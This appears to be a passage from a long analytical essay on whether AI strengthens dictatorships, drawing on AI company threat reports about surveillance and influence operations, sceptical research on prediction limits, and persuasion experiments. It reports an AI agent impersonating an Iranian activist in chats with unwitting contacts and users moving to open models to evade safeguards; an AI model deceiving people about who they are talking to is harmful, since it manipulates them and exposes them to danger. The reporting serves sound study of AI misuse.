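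Opposition groups can use the same methods. Anthropic linked one network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front. The network's members gathered data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They used almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. They also used about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to have an AI agent imitate him. The agent held political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise they were talking to an AI.

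At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media outlets. A committee approved content, and managers reviewed it after correctors had checked it. AI extended the reach of existing staff, much as it did for the Iranian security units.

AI can also help a ruler's opponents, as Forethought expected, but that is little comfort to the Iranians this network profiled. A second organisation was collecting their political views and deceiving them about whom they were talking to. They could also come to great harm if the Iranian security services obtained the files.

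### Advisers and managers

AI did advisers' work mainly by producing documents. Users at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and planning papers for a ministry, and compile databases of targets. The ministry papers included a nine-part international influence programme and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic judges that this output would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. One of the institutions, in Mashhad, also used dozens of activists to repackage the security services' public reporting. AI may have replaced some planners, but people still ran the campaign.

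A user whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates worked on a similar scale. This person ran five lines of activity against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. These included a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiles of European lawmakers and journalists, and testimony for others to deliver at the United Nations. A standing instruction file kept the AI on the same mission across hundreds of sessions, a job a human manager would otherwise do in meetings.

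A programme office writes its plans after somebody has chosen the goal. These documents therefore fall short of the advice a ruler gets from his closest confidants, and they don't show that AI has political judgement.

Some users also used AI to help secure the loyalty of human staff. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user who produced content for a pro-Russian radio station had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user scored employees' articles against a set of criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. Anthropic also found evidence that the Iranian surveillance units had vetted candidates for official posts, though it doesn't say Claude did the vetting.

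Cheap monitoring of this kind could ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence that Egorov and Sonin described, because a ruler who thinks he would notice the first signs of disloyalty might risk employing abler people. But these methods rely on what people write, so they may work best on the subordinates who are least dangerous to the ruler. A journalist's doubts may show in an article, but an intelligence chief who is planning treason will take care to sound devoted.

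### China's hundreds of operators

One operation in OpenAI's February cases used AI but still needed a very large staff. The company banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT mainly to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one draft, 300 operators were at work in the user's province. Other drafts mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces.

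The user said the teams systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models, many of them Chinese, on the teams' own machines. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the teams apparently carried it out without it. OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

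Part of the explanation is that the teams did a lot of work in person. A language model can help choose a target and write a hostile poster, but somebody still has to put it up. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up such posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online. Officers could also make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. On one occasion, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States.

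Ambition may explain more of the staff's size. The user mentioned over 100 tactics and more than 300 foreign platforms. A security ministry that saves an analyst's time doesn't have to dismiss the analyst, since there are always more critics to pursue. If that is what happened, the large staff is a sign that AI multiplied what the staff could do, not that it was of little use.

The figures may also be misleading. An official who writes a status report has good reason to make his unit look large and busy. OpenAI matched several of the user's claims to real posts and accounts, including a rare hashtag, but couldn't prove or disprove all of them. The user's work on the Japanese campaign also dates from late 2025, before most of the activity in Anthropic's report. Models have improved since, so a similar unit might need fewer people today.

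### Contractors

Many of these willing specialists don't work directly for a state. The builder of Mali's platform was probably a consultant. The user who profiled Uyghurs also drafted surveillance bids and brochures for Chinese government clients. OpenAI's June report describes a group of users who were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Besides writing posts, they used ChatGPT to produce code for automating logins and to tidy lists of accounts.

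Anthropic also banned an account whose user was building a commercial platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to somebody acting for it. The platform was still at the pilot stage and was probably meant for Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf. A ruler who buys such a product doesn't need engineers of his own who are willing to build it.

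AI makes this market easier to enter, because a small firm can now offer what only a large one could before. A government whose own officials are reluctant therefore has more outsiders to choose from. But contractors work for money and may serve several governments at once, which makes them harder to control than civil servants. They also disclose secrets in their sales material. Journalists at Forbidden Stories learned about S2T's surveillance product in 2023 from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

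Some users seem to have turned to a chatbot at the start of a project. In June, OpenAI described users who used the vocabulary of Chinese public security and wanted a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users belonged to. The company also says Chinese government entities had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people categorised as Uyghur-related and high-risk. These requests show what officials want, but not that anybody built either system.

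### How far the companies' evidence goes

Anthropic describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse. They show that one person can sometimes do the work of a team, but not how often this happens. Each company also sees only how its own services are used. Anthropic and OpenAI both block access from China, and Anthropic also blocks it from Iran, so these users had already got around the restrictions. Officials who are content with a local model, or careful enough to avoid American services, never appear in the companies' reports.

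The companies often have to infer who a user is, largely from what users reveal about themselves. In the Uyghur case, Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its officers. This uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether AI replaced other workers. A contractor working alone may have used AI in place of a whole team, but an officer might have had Arabic-speaking colleagues who didn't appear in the chats.

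The companies also usually can't see what happens after a user closes the chat window. In its overview of influence operations, Anthropic says ghost-written testimony was delivered at the UN Human Rights Council, but in its detailed account of the United Arab Emirates case, it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Both companies also have some interest in how these stories are received, since a dramatic case makes their investigators look effective and their models powerful.

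Outside researchers still value Anthropic's cases. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen analysed them for Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital surveillance, in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They point out that earlier warnings mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do and had few concrete cases to draw on. In their reading, AI can replace part of the language skill, intelligence training and software engineering that digital repression used to require. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, they also note that nothing in the cases shows this reconnaissance leading to physical attacks.

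Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* goes further and calls AI a "core engine" of the repression of critics abroad. The cases support the claim that agencies use AI at many stages of this work. They can't show how much AI has increased repression, because nobody has compared the same agency with and without it. The nearest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), in which models did some intelligence and military tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. But testing the model alone leaves out the slow approvals, bad data and office politics that limit what a real agency gets from it.

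The cases also involve fairly ordinary AI. According to Axios, all the surveillance users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. Anthropic can't monitor their use of those models, so its future reports may miss the officials most determined to use AI this way.

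## The view that AI leaves a ruler's main problems unsolved

Sceptics accept that AI has made surveillance cheaper. They doubt that this removes the main dangers to a ruler, because people hide their opposition until it is safe to show it and he still needs other people to act against his opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, set out the most developed version of this case. They concede that AI helps rulers in the short run by recognising known activists, filtering posts that contain predictable words and sorting leads for human investigators. They doubt that it can predict who will become an opponent among millions of people whom nobody yet has a reason to suspect.

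### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts dissent gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. Lowering this threshold means the police miss fewer real opponents (false negatives) but act against more harmless people (false positives), and raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

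The dilemma is severe because committed opponents are rare. The table uses invented numbers for a country of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organising against the government.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers flagged | 99% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Organisers flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
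| Share of flags that are correct | about 1% | about 7% |

Of every 100 people the loose setting flags, 99 are harmless, even though the setting sounds very accurate. If the system flags a share *s* of organisers and a share *f* of harmless people, and organisers make up a share *p* of the population, then the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Because *p* is one in 10,000, even a small *f* produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

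The loose setting catches 190 more organisers than the strict one, but it also lists about 90,000 more harmless people, or roughly 470 for each extra organiser. Whether the ruler gains depends partly on how those people react. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos argues that some of them may become threats because the state has labelled them as threats. If one in a hundred did, the loose setting would create about 1,000 new organisers, slightly more than it caught, while the strict setting would create about 100 and catch 800. A ruler who expected this reaction would do better with the strict setting, even though it misses more organisers.

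People who are flagged only get angry if they notice, for instance because the police question them or stop them from travelling. A flag that only leads to a closer look angers nobody, and AI has made closer looks cheap. Suppose an AI agent re-examined everyone on the loose list with the same accuracy as the first system. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, about 980 organisers and 1,000 harmless people would remain, so about half the remaining flags would be right. This would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 at the one to four dollars per search that Lermen and colleagues reported for unmasking forum users.

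In practice, the two checks would probably tend to be wrong about the same people. A student who shares a flat with an organiser looks suspicious in phone location data and may look just as suspicious to an AI model reading his messages. If the second check cleared only half of the harmless people, 50,000 of them would still be on the list.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in maintaining that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000, instead of one in 100, would produce the same list, with about half its names correct, without a second check. The trade-off would still exist, but many rulers could accept it.

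Their better argument is that such accuracy wouldn't last, because people change their behaviour once they know what the authorities are looking for. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People use coded language, leave their phones at home or make plans in person. A model trained on last year's organisers may then miss this year's, and its developers will find out only after the new organisers have acted.

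### Threshold whiplash and the end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two kinds of error, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten control around a politically sensitive moment and punish many harmless people. The backlash forces the leadership to loosen control abruptly. Real opponents then have more room to organise, which gives the leadership a reason to tighten again. In China, the swings are worse because Beijing judges local officials on stability. These officials will usually stop too many people rather than risk having to explain a protest to their superiors.

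Their main example is China's "zero-covid" policy, under which the authorities tried to stamp out every outbreak. A Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people with red codes went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, depositors trying to reach a protest over a banking scandal in Henan province found that their codes had turned red, and more than 1,300 reported suspicious changes. That November, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without using any forbidden words. On 7 December, Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules, but it also punished some of the protesters.

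This example supports the theory only in part. The codes were meant to track the risk of infection, so a wrong code was a failure of health policy, not a failed prediction of dissent. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that the Henan depositors were false positives, but the officials who turned their codes red seem to have known whom they wanted to stop. The protests may also have mattered less than the theory suggests. Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, counts protests in 21 provinces and on more than 200 campuses, and concludes that they affected the timing of the reversal but weren't its primary cause. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain. The example also includes only one loosening of policy, whereas whiplash would require several swings.

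A crude automated rule can give a whole population the same grievance, whereas police who arrest dissidents one at a time rarely give a factory worker in one city and a student in another the same reason to protest.

### Whether wrong arrests cost the ruler anything

The calibration dilemma matters to a ruler only if wrong arrests hurt him. Zero-covid restricted almost everybody, including people whose work and goodwill the government needed. In Xinjiang, the burden has fallen mainly on Uyghurs, who have far less power to punish the government for its mistakes.

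*From Democracies to Autocracies*, published in June 2026, describes the policing system used there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combines medical, biometric, location, utility and communications data. It has treated emotions and changes in facial expression as signs of criminality, and simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, have determined who is detained. This is a terrible way to separate dangerous people from harmless ones, but that may not matter to a government willing to detain people on a mass scale.

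The study compares this platform with five other systems: licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, a military targeting system in Israel and facial recognition payments on the Moscow metro. It follows each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, and looks for features that help a government coerce people or escape accountability.

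Lavender, the Israeli system that recommended military targets in Gaza, had a 10% margin of error in identifying people. The Israeli military says analysts check each target against international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports that the study cites, analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. A check like this removes very few errors, but it takes little staff time. At 20 seconds per target, one official could approve the whole loose list in the example above in about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks.

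In Moscow, the authorities presented the metro's Sfera system as a modern way to pay. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any planned protest. The police already had their names, so they didn't need to predict who might become an opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI does this kind of identification well.

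Across the six systems, *From Democracies to Autocracies* repeatedly found that governments merged civilian records with police data, laws left gaps, and officials ignored required checks. The study concludes that these features are "not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI systems", and they appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. This weakens any argument that the public is safe because AI makes errors. It also means that people needn't wait for machines that outperform human experts before worrying about AI and dictatorship.

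The study can't show that any of these systems kept a ruler in power. It covers only six cases, each of which had to have enough public documentation in English, and it leaves it to later research to identify features that might protect people. One case suggests that testing could be such a feature. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud detector was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and it performed worse than the system already in place. City officials shut it down after a series of audits, the only formal closure among the six. They could justify the decision with test results, whereas officials in Xinjiang have published none.

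### Fear without accuracy

Surveillance can change behaviour even when it works badly. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Because inmates couldn't tell whether he was looking, they would have to behave as if he were. According to the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos thinks much of AI's power for authoritarian leaders comes from a similar belief that the system sees everything. He and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff".

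They argue that the bluff is fragile. People who obey out of fear pretend to be loyal, so the ruler learns little about how they feel from their obedience. When they see that a mask defeats the camera, or that a local official can change a code at will, their fear can turn into anger. Anastasopoulos adds in Gultasli's interview that authoritarian rule depends on people believing that the state will leave them alone if they comply, and wrongly flagging people damages that belief.

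The table suggests that it would take a lot of wrong flags to destroy the incentive to obey. On the loose setting, a harmless person has a 1% chance of being flagged and an organiser has a 99% chance, so obeying is still much safer, even though the list contains 100,000 obedient people. The incentive disappears only when flags have little to do with what people have done, as with a rule based on facial expressions. Even then, people may avoid anything that could attract attention, because they don't know what the rule is.

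Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, reject the idea that AI simply favours autocracies. But they accept that some surveillance works as intended and makes it harder to organise anonymously, notably in Xinjiang. Being unable to organise weakens an opposition, even if its members still hate the government.

### What fear hides from the ruler

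Rulers had trouble learning the truth long before they had computers. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows what they think of him. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains that censorship helps a ruler stop his opponents from mobilising but hides how angry people are, which he also wants to know. A small incident can then set off protests that nobody in government expected, as in Tunisia. This is why some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read.

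Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested whether machine learning solves this problem. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. As Farrell explains, the posts reflect what people will say in public after decades of censorship. They are a poor guide to what the same people might say in a crisis. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter made it significantly better, because people there used the words that Weibo users avoided.

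Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changing the algorithms, the computing power or the amount of data won't solve the problem, but his own result shows that a different kind of data can reduce it. Developers train today's large language models on vast amounts of internet text, much of it uncensored, so a ministry that uses one may already have some of this benefit. Interception also helps, because people presumably speak more freely in the private messages and calls that Mali's Lakana 360 platform collects than in public, at least until they learn that the state is listening. Self-censorship is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it was for the model Yang tested, but private complaints still don't show whether someone would join a crowd.

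Officials also hide information. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI makes this old problem worse. Officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, a model trained on those figures repeats the errors, and autocracies have few open critics who could point them out. According to Anastasopoulos, regional officials in China play down signs of unrest that AI systems detect, and later systems learn from the false reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials may also invent threats to look busy when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have an interest in overstating how well those systems work.

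AI could let a ruler bypass some of these people. A central ministry with direct access to phone records doesn't have to ask a provincial governor whether his province is calm. But before a model can learn to recognise unrest, somebody has to decide which past gatherings counted as unrest, and that person may well work for the governor.

Better information may not lead to better decisions anyway. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical model of dictatorship, uses the term *degenerate autocracy* for a process in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he loses power. He therefore puts loyalty further ahead of competence when he chooses subordinates, and becomes more likely to pick the wrong policy. An AI adviser might tell him what his ministers won't, provided it hadn't been trained to flatter him.

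A commenter on Farrell's essay pointed out a weakness in this part of the sceptics' case. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without reliable information about what its citizens think. Such ignorance can make a regime fall suddenly, but a regime can evidently last for decades despite it.

### Harari's two arguments

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given rulers reasons both to want AI and to fear it. In a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, which Democracy Digest excerpted, he argued that democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were better at processing information. He thought AI might reverse this by turning dictatorships' desire to concentrate all information and power in one place from a handicap into a "decisive advantage". Farrell quotes this passage and objects that a central computer full of false data doesn't help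 anyone govern.

Harari's other argument is that a ruler can't control AI through terror. A minister obeys partly because he fears prison and fears for his family, but an AI system has no body to imprison and no relatives to threaten. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, writes that a ruler can't send an AI to the gulag. *Algorithmic A-Legality* likewise argues that threats can't force AI agents to confess or comply. It predicts that authoritarian governments will find it impossible to align these systems fully with their values or to punish them, while automation leaves more citizens redundant and disaffected.

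Developers don't need to frighten AI, because they train it and can retrain or delete a system that misbehaves. That might even work better than terror, since a frightened minister may only be pretending to obey. But the engineers who check the system for hidden loyalties can still fear the ruler, and those who do have a good reason to report that it is loyal whether it is or not. The ruler then has the same information problem with the people who run his AI that he had with his governors.

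Harari also thinks an algorithm could take control "far more easily in an authoritarian regime" than in a democracy. A plausible reason is that a dictator has already weakened the courts, newspapers and rival parties that might have questioned the algorithm's advice. In Harari's view, a takeover would only require the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough, not a robot rebellion. A dictator can protect himself by trusting AI less, but then he gets less use out of it and still needs his human advisers.

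### From watching to enforcing

Even a ruler who can identify all his opponents needs people to arrest them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's article gives Iran as a recent example. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also didn't prevent millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived because men, including foreign militiamen, were willing to fire live ammunition at protesters. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

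In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein argues that AI helps rulers more than this view suggests, easing the problem of disloyal agents and working particularly well against challenges from outside the regime. The two positions are partly compatible. AI monitoring might, for instance, warn a commander that one of his units is likely to refuse an order to fire, but he would still need to find another unit that would obey it.

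## Do propaganda and psychological profiling change what people believe?

A ruler needs fewer men willing to shoot protesters if most people see no reason to protest. Guriev and Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many recent dictators have survived mainly by convincing citizens that they govern well. Earlier dictators relied on fear and often publicised their brutality. General Franco, in Spain, had a special sentence for executions that he wanted the newspapers to cover. An "informational autocrat" holds elections, talks about economic performance and tries to hide whatever violence he uses. The paper's examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela.

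*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a dictatorship in which citizens can't directly see whether their leader is competent. They judge him by their own living standards, by state propaganda and by what a well-informed elite says in the independent media, and they overthrow him if they decide he is incompetent. He can improve his propaganda, censor the media, buy off the elite or equip the police to put down a revolt, but he then can't spend that money on raising living standards. Open violence also damages his image as a capable leader.

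Such a ruler has less use for torturers and more for television producers, pollsters and psychologists who can tell him what the public will believe. Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, had organised death squads but later paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested death threats against a television magnate, Montesinos instead stripped the man of his Peruvian citizenship, so that the rules against foreign ownership barred him from owning a television station.

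The evidence that dictators have become less violent is fairly good. Among those who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% were responsible for more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of the 2000s group. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Human rights groups report such abuses more fully than they used to, so the real decline may be larger.

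These figures don't show that persuasion has replaced violence. Guriev and Treisman themselves mention other possible causes, including foreign pressure and surveillance that lets the police stop troublemakers early. To find out whether propaganda changes minds, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio carried little politics until 1929, when the Weimar government added news with a pro-government slant and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used these two changes to measure how radio affected the Nazi vote.

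They used the position and power of each transmitter, and a model of how terrain weakens a signal, to predict how well each locality could receive broadcasts. Comparing people who owned radios with people who didn't would have been unreliable, because the two groups differed in other ways, such as income. They then followed the same localities from one election to the next, which cancels out any permanent feature of a town, such as its main religion. A hidden difference between places with good and bad reception could still distort the results, but only if it hurt the Nazis until January 1933 and helped them afterwards.

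While the Weimar government controlled the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive it. Adena and her co-authors estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. The effect reversed within five weeks of Nazi control. They estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. Those 2.9 points were about a quarter of what the party had gained since the previous November, so most of the gain had other causes. By then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

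Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, had promised "a masterpiece of propaganda" for that campaign, and he later said the Nazis couldn't have taken power as they did without radio. Yet the Weimar government's news programmes seem to have swayed more votes than his broadcasts. The comparison is a poor test of skill, because the government's programmes had many months to influence voters and Goebbels had only five weeks. Still, changing who ran the stations was enough to reverse the effect of radio, even though the transmitters and most of the listeners were the same.

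Radio continued to influence Germans once the dictatorship was secure. Adena and colleagues found that it increased both antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. These effects were strongest where antisemitism was long-standing, which the researchers judged partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. Where people had historically lived alongside a sizeable Jewish community without being antisemitic, propaganda reduced both the letters and the deportations.

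This backfire indicates that at least part of the broadcasts' effect came from listeners changing their views, and that some of them turned against the regime. If the broadcasts had only shown antisemites that the state wouldn't punish them, nobody should have become less willing to denounce a neighbour.

### Cambridge Analytica and messages matched to personality

Radio sends everybody the same message, so it repels some listeners while persuading others. Psychological profiling is meant to avoid this by matching the message to each person. The best-known firm to claim it could do this was Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data on the people who took it and on their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's count.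 He gave the consultancy's parent company personality scores based on such data. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In his example, an anxious voter would see a gun-rights advertisement about a burglary, while a voter who valued tradition would see one with a father and son hunting.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, seized the company's computers and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It found that the company mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company probably exaggerated when it claimed to hold 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. Its models had some success with the people whose data trained them but were probably much less accurate for anybody else. Internal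 messages showed that some of its staff were sceptical. The regulator was investigating the use of personal data, so it didn't test whether the advertisements changed any votes.

Profiling of this kind depends on identifying the trait correctly and on a message matched to that trait working better than an ordinary one. Suppose that a well-matched advertisement persuades one extra person in 100, that a badly matched one loses one in 100, and that the profile is right 60% of the time. The net gain is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 people per 100, or one extra person in 500.

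Controlled tests have mostly examined the second step, and their results conflict. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities worked better than others. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to give the politician slightly more money, about two dollars in every hundred for a typical difference in how liberal they were. But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it, and a campaign can often find out someone's ideology without a psychologist.

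Two other experiments found no clear advantage in tailoring messages to individuals. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write a message for that person. The messages were persuasive, but no more so overall than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same on controversial American issues. One possible reason is that tailoring helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out. Researchers dispute how often they do, although the paper adds that most scholars believe tailoring works.

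The studies' results may differ because a small advantage is easy to miss in a small experiment. These findings don't apply to the profiles that security services build of individual dissidents, which are used to recruit or threaten them and don't have to change their opinions.

### What the large AI experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a study large enough to detect small differences. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these people with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

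Conversations typically moved opinion by around nine points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one, even when the researchers trained models on people's attitudes, demographic details and party preferences.

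Information helped more. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some techniques that psychologists have studied for years did worse than the simple instruction. They included moral reframing, which restates an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and draws out personal experiences.

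Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model using every method at once would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation, but that may not deter a ruler who has silenced the country's fact-checkers. The falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. Inaccuracy apparently rises because models pushed to make more claims run out of true ones.

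Hause Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on real elections in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to a press summary (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). These figures are average changes in how warmly people favoured a candidate, not the percentage of voters who switched sides.

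The same researchers found shifts of about ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Many voters probably had weaker opinions on that than on Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted a month. Lin's chatbots did adapt to people's stated political preferences, but supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success, and chatbots barred from using facts were far less persuasive.

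Two follow-up studies suggest that these abilities matter outside opinion surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes and found sizeable effects, including on whether people signed real petitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI can now write to individual voters more cheaply and persuasively than a ruler's media adviser can.

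Persuasive AI is also widely available. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each step and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. An opposition party could do the same with little money, so skill at writing persuasive messages is unlikely, on its own, to give a ruler a lasting advantage.

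### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk about politics with a machine designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a full-featured assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

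For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive chat on the same subject. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it can come up in any discussion of jobs or money.

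Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the quiet persuasion would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded over a month as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg's study did, it would fall to about 0.14, still four times the effect of the quiet persuasion.

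The tenfold gap arose partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to the platform. But Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect was still only 0.068 among users who did encounter the argument, so rarity accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five probably arose mostly because passing remarks are less persuasive. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in these conversations, compared with 212 in the open chat.

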